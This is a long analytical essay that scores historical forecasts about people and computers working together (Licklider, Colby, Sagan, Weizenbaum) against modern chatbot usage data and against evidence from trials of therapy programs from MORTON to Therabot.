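"Man-Computer Symbiosis", Licklider's 1960 paper, borrowed the biological term for two species that live in close dependence, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. At the time, a computer user had to work out a problem completely before handing it over, then wait for the results. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way, spending the next day with a programmer and receiving a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week. He wanted a computer that could help while its user was still working out what to ask.

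Licklider expected people to set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, answer questions, run simulations and draw graphs. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status".

Licklider's evidence came from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did in his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he had to compare six sets of results on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often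 chose what to attempt based on whether the clerical work was feasible.

A sample of one is weak evidence, and Licklider himself hoped that he wasn't typical. Still, his figure puts a limit on how much a partner could help someone like him. If a computer did all the preparation, he could do

1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7

times as much thinking in the same hours. If it did half the preparation, he could do

1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.425) ≈ 1.7

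times as much. Early evidence on chatbots is closer to the lower figure. In an experiment that the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published in 2023, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in 40 per cent less time, which also works out at about 1.7 times the output, and evaluators rated their work more highly. Writing a press release isn't research, though, so the match is a loose one.

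### Speech in five years, and a partnership of "10 or 500"

Licklider thought a computer would probably have to recognise about 2,000 spoken words, half of them ordinary and half technical, to be a true partner. Nobody could build such a machine in 1960, but he wrote that several organisations would happily agree to develop one "on a five-year basis" if people spoke clearly, as if dictating, and without an unusual accent. Two or three years earlier, such a machine had seemed ten or fifteen years away. Estimates had fallen because researchers had begun to analyse speech with computers, and some thought that sophisticated programs could recognise speech without much knowledge of how it works.

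That puts the forecast at 1965. IBM researchers passed the mark in the mid-1980s with a system that recognised 5,000 words, though the speaker had to pause after each one. The forecast was about twenty years too early, or 32 years if the system had to handle speech at normal speed, which dictation software first did in 1997. The older, more pessimistic estimate would have been closer, but the optimists were right that a program could work without a deep understanding of speech. By November 2026, 250 million people a week were talking or dictating to ChatGPT, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a report in the newsletter Big Technology.

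Licklider's forecasts about libraries were more accurate. He expected that within ten or fifteen years there would be "thinking centers" that combined a library with a shared computer, and he thought they might grow into a network. He doubted that computers would ever hold the full text of scientific papers, and expected them to store mainly figures and references. Dialog's collections of research abstracts appeared within that time and in roughly the form he described. His doubt about full text held up less well, since publishers now store nearly all new papers on computers.

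Licklider's best-known remark is about how long the partnership would last. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He reasoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in history.

Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years is so wide that it could hardly be wrong, so it doesn't count as a precise forecast. But it shows that he knew how little anyone could say about the end date, at a time when Simon was predicting that machines would learn every human job within twenty years. Licklider also got the order of the stages right, with a long period of people and computers working together before machines could work alone.

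The partnership between people and computers has lasted longer in some fields than in others. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. By the late 2010s, a person could add almost nothing to the best chess programs. In most other intellectual work, the partnership continues more than sixty years after Licklider described it.

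### Communicating through computers

In 1968 Licklider and Robert Taylor, who ran computing research at ARPA, predicted in *The Computer as a Communication Device* that "in a few years" people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They had just attended a computer-aided project meeting held by Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. Everyone sat in one room around six screens. Speakers could call up the files behind their outlines, and anyone could point at the text with a mouse. Licklider and Taylor thought the group had done a week's work in two days.

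One meeting with no comparison group, judged by two enthusiasts, is weak evidence, but they also offered an argument. They defined communication as building and comparing models of the same thing. They suggested that telephone calls may be worse than meetings because callers have no shared diagram to point at and change, rather than because they can't see each other's faces.

Licklider and Taylor thought that working networks might reach critical size in as little as six years, by 1974, "if everyone got onto the bandwagon". They had some power to make this happen, since Taylor's office was planning a network of 14 computers. That network, the ARPANET, made its first connections in 1969. By 1974 it linked dozens of computers, and researchers relied on it for email. The forecast came true on time for those researchers, but the general public didn't start going online in large numbers until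 the mid-1990s, about twenty years later.

The stronger claim, that communicating through a machine would be better than meeting in person, is still not true in general. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav reported in 2022 that pairs of people working by video call came up with fewer ideas than pairs in the same room, though they were no worse at choosing the best idea. The study doesn't quite test Licklider and Taylor's claim, because they cared more about sharing documents than about seeing faces. They also expected that people would seldom make a purely business trip, but companies still budget for business travel. Their description of online communities as "not of common location, but of common interest", however, would serve as a definition today.

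### What people use chatbots for

Chatbots now have a much wider public than the scientists, engineers and military commanders Licklider had in mind. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February 2026. Roughly one in twelve users pays for it.

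*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what people do with ChatGPT. Most of the team worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in the findings, but they had access to data that outsiders lack. They used 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. To protect privacy, the team had a language model label individual messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context. They compared its labels with human judgements on a public set of conversations.

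The table gives the shares for the main topics and some smaller ones. The figures for the smaller topics come from United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

| Topic | Share of ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 28.3% |
| Writing | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
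| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% |

The team labelled work separately because a message on any of these topics can be for work. Work accounted for about 47 per cent of use in June 2024, according to Gizmodo, and about 30 per cent a year later, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Work messages increased over that year, but other messages increased faster. Writing made up 40 per cent of the work messages. In about two thirds of writing requests, people wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they already had.

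Much of this is the clerical help that Licklider wanted. He had complained that finding information took far longer than digesting it, and about a fifth of messages are requests for information. OpenAI now claims that ChatGPT handles one search-like query for every five that Google handles, though it hasn't explained how it compared them, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) points out. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the rate in mid-2025, a 30 per cent share for work comes to

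0.30 × 2.5 billion = 750 million

messages a day. On the criterion that large numbers of people must actually do the thing, his forecast of use has come true.

Licklider was less accurate about who would use computers. He thought a company president would take up a computer only as a hobby, and that business offices would leave direct contact with computers to specialists. Chatterji and colleagues later found that educated people in highly paid professional jobs were more likely than others to use ChatGPT for work. Licklider also thought mainly of graphs and calculations and gave little attention to ordinary prose, which turned out to be the main thing people want help with at work.

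Data from 2026 don't change this much. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* shows that the balance between work and other uses stayed in line with earlier trends in the first quarter. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media were the fastest-growing use, at 7.8 per cent of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal matters made up 55 to 64 per cent of conversations, with coursework counted separately. All of OpenAI's figures probably understate the share for work, because they cover accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and warns that it therefore probably under-represents business and technical use.

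### Why online posts put therapy first

Relationships, personal reflection, games and role play together made up 2.3 per cent of the ChatGPT sample. By contrast, a ranking of uses of generative AI by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in April 2025, put therapy and companionship first. He based it on posts on forums such as Reddit.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a similarly low share. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts. Software removed requests to write stories and other content, then picked out conversations in which people wanted coaching, counselling, company, relationship advice or role play for emotional or psychological reasons. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 per cent. Companionship and role play together made up less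 than 0.5 per cent of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role play less than 0.1 per cent.

Forum posts overstate how common such conversations are because people post about things that surprised or moved them, and rarely about having an email corrected. But a ranking of posts can reflect how much a use matters to the person, which logs don't measure. Suppose someone sends ChatGPT 98 messages about spreadsheets in a week and two about a failing marriage. Personal matters make up 2 per cent of that person's use in the logs, yet the marriage may well be what the person remembers. If every user did the same, the logs would still show 2 per cent, even though every user was confiding in ChatGPT.

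Labels can hide personal conversations too. A request to reword a message to an estranged brother counts as writing, and a question about sleeping badly may count as practical guidance. A broader definition gives a bigger number. When Anthropic looked at a million Claude conversations in 2026, it found that about 6 per cent of them were requests for personal advice, as University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes. Health made up 27 per cent of these, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and money 11 per cent. Advice on relationships was therefore only

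0.06 × 0.12 ≈ 0.7 per cent

of all conversations.

The results also depend on whose logs the researchers use. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role play, and admits only adults. People who want a companion have good reason to use a companion app, whose conversations appear in neither Anthropic's data nor OpenAI's. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share, and self-expression made up 16.7 per cent of its sample. That is several times the share in OpenAI's own sample, though the category includes small talk and role play as well as personal reflection.

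The logs are the better guide to how often people have these conversations, and even their low percentages describe a lot of conversations. At the 2025 rate, relationships and personal reflection came to

0.019 × 2.5 billion ≈ 48 million

messages a day, and games and role play to another 10 million. If the same 1.9 per cent applied to people instead of messages, then among ChatGPT's current weekly users it would be

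0.019 × 1.2 billion ≈ 23 million

people. The true number could be lower, if a few heavy users send most of these messages, or much higher, if many people send one or two. Licklider's 1960 paper contains nothing about this use. His computer was a colleague for technical work, and he seems not to have considered that people might tell it their troubles.

### Agents that finish the job alone

An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps without waiting for a person to approve each step. By 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and OpenAI reported more than two million weekly users for its agent Codex. Agents are a harder test of Licklider's division of labour than a chatbot that corrects emails.

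One part of his paper anticipated agents well. He pointed out that instructions to a computer specify every step in order, while instructions to a person specify a goal and some way to tell when it has been reached. Nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a plan of every turn, for example. Licklider expected that computers would "in due course" devise their own procedures for reaching stated goals. He gave no date, but people now instruct agents by giving them goals.

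The rest of the division has held up only in part. People still usually choose the goal, but an agent repairing a program forms its own hypotheses about the fault, chooses a method, tries another if the first fails and tests the result. Licklider gave most of those jobs to people. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a person supplies a problem and a way of scoring answers, and language models propose and improve the solutions. The models therefore form the hypotheses, which is hard to call routine work. Licklider did qualify his forecast, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future.

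An agent that works alone all day also has little of the symbiosis Licklider described. Its user hands over a problem and comes back for the answer, much like the computer users of 1960 whose long waits Licklider wanted to end. Unlike the programs of that time, which halted when they met a case nobody had foreseen, an agent tries something else. That makes it far more useful, but the user, whom Licklider expected to judge the results, then has a day's worth of unfamiliar decisions to check.

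Licklider and Taylor came closer to predicting an agent that works as an assistant. In 1968 they described the OLIVER, a set of programs that would take notes, learn who its owner's friends were and what the owner valued, and handle minor matters for the owner. They didn't say when it would arrive. Faisal reports that OpenAI made its always-on agent, Dots, available to paying users worldwide in December 2026. The limit to paying users is relevant to another of Licklider and Taylor's concerns. They thought the effect on society would depend mainly on whether being online was "a privilege or a right", because a network open only to a favoured few might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity.

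*The Computer as a Communication Device* predicted that programs would supplement people's abilities rather than compete with them, and that unemployment would disappear "from the face of the earth forever". It reasoned, perhaps half in jest, that adapting software to each new generation of computers would eventually keep the whole population busy debugging. Programmers now delegate much of their debugging to AI agents.

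## Colby and Sagan on therapy by computer

In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues forecast that one computer could give psychotherapy to "several hundred patients an hour", with a human therapist in charge. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined public booths where anyone could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars. Both were right that computers could offer this kind of help cheaply to very large numbers of people. Some programs have reduced symptoms of depression in trials, though mostly over a few weeks and compared with little or no treatment. But most people who now turn to a computer for emotional support use general-purpose chatbots, which no clinician prescribes or supervises.

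### The 1966 program and the shortage of therapists

Many American psychiatrists and psychologists of the 1960s dreamed of automating their work, according to *Not So Automated Psychotherapy*, a conference paper on the period. Colby wanted to automate therapy because there were too few therapists. McCorduck (2020), who worked at Stanford at the time, recalls in *The Promise of the Doctor Program* that a patient in a state psychiatric hospital might, with luck, see a therapist once a month. Colby argued that a program available at any hour would be better than that, whatever its faults.

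In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) presented a program that worked much like ELIZA but was meant to treat people. The patient could type anything on a teletype and then signal for a reply. Spitzer and Endicott (1975) write in *Computer Applications in Psychiatry* that most of the program's replies asked a question, rephrased what the patient had typed or expressed a wish to help, and that a few offered an interpretation. One person typed "I hate you, you stupid machine" and got the reply "What don't you like about me". The conversation continued like this until the person told the program it was "all goofed up".

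Colby and his colleagues admitted in their paper that almost everyone who used the program felt annoyed or frustrated, often because it failed to answer a relevant question. They wrote that the program needed further work before clinical use. If it then proved beneficial, they expected hospitals and psychiatric centres with too few therapists to adopt it widely.

Their figure of several hundred patients an hour relied on time-sharing, in which a large computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. A system that handled 300 patients an hour for 40 hours a week could give

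300 × 40 = 12,000

patients a weekly session. American state hospitals held about 450,000 people in 1966, so fewer than 40 such systems could have seen every one of them each week. It is easy to see why this appealed to a psychiatrist whose patients were waiting a month.

The therapist who helped to design and run the system "would not be replaced", but would become much more efficient by no longer having to treat patients one at a time. Weizenbaum quoted this passage with dismay in the introduction to his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (read aloud in Grimm, 2023). Weizenbaum thought a helper had to share in the patient's experience to be of any use. Colby replied that nobody was available to listen to these patients, and asked whether they should be left in anguish.

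### Sagan's telephone booths

Sagan's version appeared in "In Praise of Robots", an essay in the January 1975 issue of *Natural History* that the magazine Computers and People (1975) reprinted in May. He reproduced the best-known ELIZA conversation, in which the program's last reply reused an earlier remark about a boyfriend. He called that reply astonishing and almost perceptive. Sagan knew that programmers had prepared the replies, but joked that the same was true of human therapists. He acknowledged that most conversations with such programs were much less striking.

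He then imagined a network of computer terminals, "something like arrays of large telephone booths", offering an attentive and mostly non-directive therapist for a few dollars a session. He accepted that no existing program was good enough for psychiatric use. Tantam (2006) points out in *Machine as psychotherapist* that George Lucas's 1971 film *THX 1138* had already shown citizens taking their troubles to a machine in a public booth.

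Sagan and Colby are often quoted together, but they forecast different things. Colby wanted a tool for hospitals. Sagan's booths would serve anyone who could pay, and although he wrote that the computer therapist would be "tested", he didn't mention a clinician supervising it. Neither gave a date, so the timing of their forecasts can't be checked.

Sagan thought confidentiality was probably the most important problem left to solve. Making a program good enough took much longer than he seems to have expected, but confidentiality is still a problem. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection of conversations with a therapist.

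### Interviews and lessons came before conversation

Computers first became useful in psychiatry by asking fixed questions. In the mid-1960s Warner Slack, a doctor at the University of Wisconsin, had a computer take medical histories directly from patients. John Greist, who later became a psychiatrist there, saw a computer interview in 1965 during his internship. According to Psychiatric Times' *Physician Fills Niche With Self-Administered Psychotherapy Programs*, Greist had been forgetting to ask patients important questions and had noticed that the wording of a question changed the answer. A computer would ask every question in the same words each time. Greist first planned programs for doctors but found that they wouldn't use one unless it saved them time, so from 1967 he concentrated on programs for patients.

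Patients were surprisingly willing to confide in these programs. In the 1970s, Greist developed one to interview suicidal patients. According to Tangorra's *The Personal Computer as Therapist*, the patients preferred it to an interview with a therapist, and it predicted suicide attempts more accurately than experienced clinicians did. Tantam cites several studies in which people answered a computer more honestly about shameful subjects, such as drinking, drug use and not taking their medication. This evidence supports Colby and Sagan's assumption that people would talk to a machine about private matters, though it comes from questionnaires, not free conversation.

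Treatment by computer also worked better without conversation. The psychologist Peter Lang built a device that played people with phobias recorded instructions to relax and then picture increasingly frightening scenes. When a patient became anxious and pressed a switch, the device played more relaxation instructions and returned to an easier scene. Spitzer and Endicott report that early comparisons suggested it was as effective as a live therapist. But they judged conversational therapy programs to be "a long way from practical application". One of the interviewing programs from Colby's group still needed a person to translate the patient's English into a code it could process.

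In *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (1982), Selmi, Klein and colleagues thought computers were unlikely to deliver psychotherapy as therapists practised it, but might deliver packaged, structured treatments for specific problems. That forecast held up for about forty years, much longer than most forecasts about computer conversation from the same period.

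Their own program, MORTON, delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and correct distorted thoughts that make them feel worse. It used mostly multiple-choice questions because it couldn't interpret much free text. In one lesson, a boss shouts at an employee, and the patient has to choose how the employee will feel. The right answer is depressed if the employee thinks "I can't do anything right", and angry if the employee thinks the boss has a nerve. The lesson illustrates that the same event can cause different feelings depending on what a person thinks about it. Each session lasted 40 to 50 minutes, and patients had homework between sessions.

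In a randomised trial published in 1990, the researchers assigned 36 people with depression to six sessions with the program, six sessions with a human therapist or a waiting list. Both treated groups improved much more than the waiting-list group and were still better off two months later. The researchers found no difference between the computer and the therapist.

But with only 12 people in each group, it could hardly have found one. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with *n* people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about √(16 ÷ *n*) standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores are spread. Here that comes to

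√(16 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.15

which is larger than the usual benefit of psychotherapy over no treatment at all. The therapist could have been considerably better than MORTON without the trial showing it.

A larger trial that Greist and colleagues published in 2002 did show such a difference. It tested a program for obsessive-compulsive disorder that patients used by telephone, pressing keys to work through the treatment. On a standard 40-point scale, symptoms fell by about 5.6 points with the program, 8.0 with a therapist and 1.7 with relaxation exercises. Greist had already said that the best behaviour therapists did much better than the program, but that fewer than 10 per cent of patients could get to one, which was the same argument Colby had made with weaker evidence.

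### Colby's own later program

Colby kept trying to make computers hold therapeutic conversations. In 1991 he released Overcoming Depression, a program for personal computers billed as a way to make patients "experts in their own depression", according to History News Network's *Intimacy at a Distance*. It combined written lessons in cognitive therapy with a mode that let users type freely. In *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, Colby wrote that he was no linguist, only a psychiatrist who wanted to use computers for talk therapy.

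The evidence for the program was poor. In a 1993 trial with 22 depressed hospital patients, those who had cognitive therapy with a person improved more than those who used the program. Colby had wanted to help hospital patients in 1966, but they may be harder to treat with a program than the volunteers in most other trials, who usually have milder symptoms.

Colby had also moved away from the forecast that a therapist would run the system. His company sold the program to individuals, who could use it at home without seeing a psychiatrist. He defended this by saying that a computer doesn't burn out or look down on anyone. Other people were already selling similar software. Tangorra describes a psychiatrist who had written some forty programs for one model of home computer, on problems such as shyness, jealousy and impotence. Therapy software therefore began moving from the clinic to the home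 long before chatbots could hold a good conversation.

### Internet programs and the people who stopped using them

The internet removed most of the practical limits on how many people a program could reach, but it also made it easy to give up. MoodGYM, a free Australian website, taught CBT in five modules. In a randomised trial, 41 of the 182 people assigned to it finished them all, or 22.5 per cent. Among 19,607 members of the public who used the site on their own, 97 did:

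97 ÷ 19,607 ≈ 0.5 per cent

The people in the trial had agreed to take part, and researchers telephoned them every week. Some of the public users were probably just curious, and others may have got what they needed from a single module. Still, a program's success in a trial may be a poor guide to what happens when anyone can use it.

Tantam cites an analysis that estimated an 81 per cent chance that a computer-based treatment was cost-effective. In 2006 the body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) recommended two programs, including Beating the Blues, for depression. A trial of 691 patients, published in 2015, tested Beating the Blues and another program, MoodGYM, in ordinary general practice. Adding either program to usual GP care produced no benefit for depression at four months. The typical patient completed two of the eight sessions of Beating the Blues, or one of the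 six that the trial counted for MoodGYM.

Human support helps a little. In a 2021 analysis that pooled data from 39 trials, people whose online CBT included guidance from a person scored 0.8 points lower on a 27-point depression scale at the end of treatment than people who used it alone, but the difference had disappeared by six months. Colby was therefore reasonable to expect that a therapist would stay involved, but the gain is small enough that a health service might prefer to spend the therapist's time on patients with more serious problems.

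### Woebot and Therabot

The psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot in 2017 to make CBT more engaging by presenting it as a chat. *A Suite of Mobile Conversational Agents for Daily Stress Management (Popbots)* describes how it led users through short lessons and exercises. People had written its replies in advance, so in that respect it was closer to MORTON and ELIZA than to ChatGPT. According to *Waiting for a digital therapist*, the company's website called Woebot a "personal mental health ally" rather than a therapist, but also advertised that it had no appointments or waiting rooms.

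In Woebot's first randomised trial, 70 students and other young adults used either the chatbot or an e-book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell in the Woebot group but not in the e-book group, a moderate difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety fell in both groups. Darcy was one of the researchers, and a longer, independent trial would have been more convincing.

About 1.5 million people had used Woebot by the time the company shut the app down on 30 June 2025. Darcy mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration, which had no clear route for a product that used language models. Woebot's users could meanwhile talk to ChatGPT, which didn't need that authorisation because its makers didn't offer it as a medical treatment. Trying to follow the clinical route therefore put Woebot's company at a disadvantage.

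Therabot was the first therapy chatbot based on a language model to go through a randomised trial. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained it on conversations that they and other specialists had written to show good practice. For the trial, published in March 2025, they recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

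Symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points on the same 27-point depression scale among depressed participants who used Therabot, and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points was about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological treatment, and it was similar at eight weeks. Anxiety and concerns about eating improved too. Participants used the chatbot for about six hours on average, so dropout was much less of a problem than it had been for the websites.

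Therabot also came closest to the arrangement Colby had described, in which one program treated many patients while clinicians supervised it. Staff reviewed the conversations afterward and had to contact participants 15 times about a possible danger, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice.

### Objections from clinicians

Critics usually complain that these trials compare the program with too weak an alternative. The table sorts the main results by what the comparison group received.

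| The other group received | Program (year of trial) | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (waiting list) | Therabot (2025) | Much better |
| An e-book | Woebot (2017) | Better for depression, no better for anxiety |
| Usual care from a GP | Beating the Blues, MoodGYM (2015) | No better |
| A human therapist | MORTON (1990) | No clear difference, but a very small trial |
| A human therapist | Overcoming Depression (1993) | Worse |
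| A human therapist | Greist's telephone program (2002) | Worse |

The programs did best against a waiting list and worst against a therapist. They treated different conditions, and the newest is far more capable than the others, so the table can't show how Therabot would compare with a therapist. But it suggests caution about the size of Therabot's benefit. People on a waiting list may put off doing anything else about their problems because they know treatment is coming. People who get the new treatment expect it to work, which can itself make them feel better.

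Supporters of these programs reply, as Colby did, that many people would otherwise get no treatment, so a waiting list is a fair comparison. That was a good argument in 1966, but it is weaker now that anyone with a phone can talk to a general-purpose chatbot for free. The most useful trial would compare a chatbot designed for therapy with an ordinary one, because that is the choice most people have.

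A second objection is that the trials are too short. In one trial Tantam describes, people with symptoms of stress who followed a computer program improved about as much as people who saw a student therapist, but six months later the computer group had lost its gains. A 2024 review of 18 randomised trials of therapy chatbots, with 3,477 participants, found small benefits for depression and anxiety that were greatest after about eight weeks of use, but no detectable benefit at three months' follow-up. Many of those trials tested older chatbots with prewritten replies. A benefit that fades after people stop may also matter less with a chatbot, because they can keep using it or go back to it whenever symptoms return, which is harder with a course of human therapy.

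Research on mental health chatbots has not kept up with the technology. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* notes that developers produced many kinds of chatbot for mental illness during the COVID-19 pandemic. A 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. Language models were the subject of 45 per cent of the new studies in 2024, but only 16 per cent of the studies of language models tested whether they helped patients.

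The most serious objection is about emergencies. A therapist who thinks a patient is about to attempt suicide can telephone someone or arrange a hospital bed. Developers have known about this problem for decades. Barney, a program that Tangorra describes for schools and youth clubs in Wisconsin, asked questions about the user's state of mind and switched to a list of local services if the answers suggested serious trouble. This was sensible, but it relied on the user to seek help.

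General-purpose chatbots now have similar safeguards, with mixed results. In a study published in August 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots generally answered the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions as clinicians would want, but were inconsistent on the ones in between. Newer models may do better.

The best reply to this objection is that a person in danger often has nobody else to talk to. In a study of Greist's telephone program, patients made 72 per cent of their calls outside office hours. His earlier interview program also suggests that a computer can be good at identifying people at risk. But identifying them only helps if somebody then acts, and in the Therabot trial that was the staff's job.

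### How the parts of the forecast scored

Colby's forecast of capacity was correct and much too modest. At the rate of mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 48 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection, or two million an hour. If a typical conversation contained 20 of them, that would be

2,000,000 ÷ 20 = 100,000

conversations an hour, several hundred times what Colby expected of one system. Most of those conversations are not therapy, and ChatGPT runs on many computers, so the comparison is loose. But even if only one in a hundred resembled a therapy session, the number would be about 1,000 an hour.

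Sagan's prediction about price has also held up well. Three dollars in 1975 is worth about 18 dollars now. A session with a therapist in the United States commonly costs more than 100 dollars, while most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing.

The predictions earn only partial credit for effectiveness. Colby's forecast depended on the method proving beneficial, and the 1966 method never did. Structured programs with little conversation were helping some people by 1990. Both men had in mind a program that converses freely, and such a program first produced good results in a randomised trial in 2025. Those results still need to be confirmed against stronger comparison groups.

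The forecast about supervision was right where health services are in charge. In England, many people now refer themselves for NHS talking therapy through a chatbot that asks about their symptoms and passes the answers to a clinician. A 2024 study of 129,400 patients found that referrals rose by 15 per cent in services that used the chatbot and by 6 per cent in similar services that didn't. The chatbot interviews patients, as Slack's and Greist's programs did, and has not replaced the therapist. The FDA has also cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults who take antidepressants for depression. But prescription apps have been a difficult business, and Pear Therapeutics, the best-known company selling them, went bankrupt in 2023.

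Outside health services, supervision is mostly absent, and it would be hard to provide. The Therabot staff stepped in 28 times for 106 people in four weeks. Among ChatGPT's weekly users, perhaps 23 million raise relationships or personal reflection. If they needed help as often, staff would have to step in

23,000,000 × (28 ÷ 106) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.5 million

times a week. That is certainly too high, because everyone in the trial had significant symptoms and most of ChatGPT's users don't. But a tenth of it would still be 150,000 a week. Colby expected a computer to let one therapist look after many more patients, and it does, up to a point. He didn't consider what would happen when the number of users grew far beyond what therapists could supervise.

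Sagan was right that people would use a computer therapist outside the clinic, but wrong that they would do so in booths. He assumed that computers would stay too expensive to own, so people would have to travel to a terminal and pay by the session. The home telephone was a better guide to how people would use computer therapy. The Nation's *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy* places it in a tradition of therapy at a distance that includes Freud's letters to patients, radio phone-in programmes and suicide hotlines, all of which people could use from home.

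### Who uses a computer for support, and which one

Many people now seek this help from computers. In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, published in November 2025, 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Two thirds of those did so at least once a month, and 93 per cent found the advice helpful, although that isn't evidence that their mental health improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that about a third of the roughly 2,000 people it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. They most often used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

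Purpose-built therapy apps have reached far fewer people than general chatbots. Woebot had 1.5 million users in eight years, while an estimated 23 million people used ChatGPT for personal topics in a single week. People already have a general chatbot open for other reasons, and they can go from asking about a work email to asking about the colleague who upset them without deciding that they need therapy.

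The forecasters broadly foresaw the demand but expected a different product. This is truer of Colby in 1966 than of Sagan, who described something people would buy for themselves, or of Colby in 1991, who was selling it to them. Sagan did expect the computer therapist to be tested first, but people began using ChatGPT for support before anyone had run a trial of it for that purpose.

Colby was also less accurate about who would benefit. He wanted to help people in state hospitals, who were often severely ill and had almost no access to a therapist. Those hospitals now hold fewer than 40,000 people, mainly because states closed most of their beds, not because computers treated the patients. Many people with severe mental illness now live in prisons or on the street, where they can't easily use a chatbot. The trials have mostly recruited volunteers with milder problems, and the surveys cover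 people who already have a phone and regularly use it.

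## Weizenbaum's warnings about what people would believe of machines

Joseph Weizenbaum was much more alarmed by people's reactions to ELIZA than Colby or Sagan were. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned that even a short conversation with a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people, and he argued that some work, including therapy, should never be given to machines. He was right that people would confide in programs and overestimate them. But the delusions that doctors have since linked to chatbots mostly followed long and intense use, and the machines became far more capable than he expected. Events can't prove or refute his moral argument, though several American states have passed laws that are partly in line with it.

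### The secretary who asked for privacy

In the book's introduction, Weizenbaum describes three reactions to his program that shocked him. Psychiatrists thought it could grow into automatic therapy, its users became emotionally involved with it, and many people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested saving everyone's conversations so that he could examine them, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that very short exposure to the program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

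Weizenbaum had told the story of the secretary before, in his 1967 paper, and drawn a milder conclusion. He wrote there that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", and treated her request as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. He doesn't say in either version what she typed. She may have been confiding in the program, or may just have disliked her boss reading over her shoulder. People who objected to the saved conversations needn't have thought the computer was a person either, since most people would object to a colleague reading their diary.

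The 1967 paper also mentions that new users were told to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend that they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. A user who follows those instructions will look very much like one who has been fooled.

Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, calls the evidence about ELIZA's effect on its users anecdotal. He collects several explanations for the effect, including ignorance of computers, a habit of treating things as human, and the ordinary ability to suspend disbelief. Weizenbaum's stories fit all of these explanations, and Weizenbaum ran no experiment that could have distinguished between them.

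### Turkle's users, who played along

Sherry Turkle, who taught courses on computers and society with Weizenbaum at MIT, gave a different account in *The Second Self* (1984). In a passage that Alibi's *My Old Girlfriend Eliza* quotes, she describes people "trying to protect their relationship with ELIZA" by avoiding anything that would draw a predictable reply, which they could do only with some idea of how the program worked.

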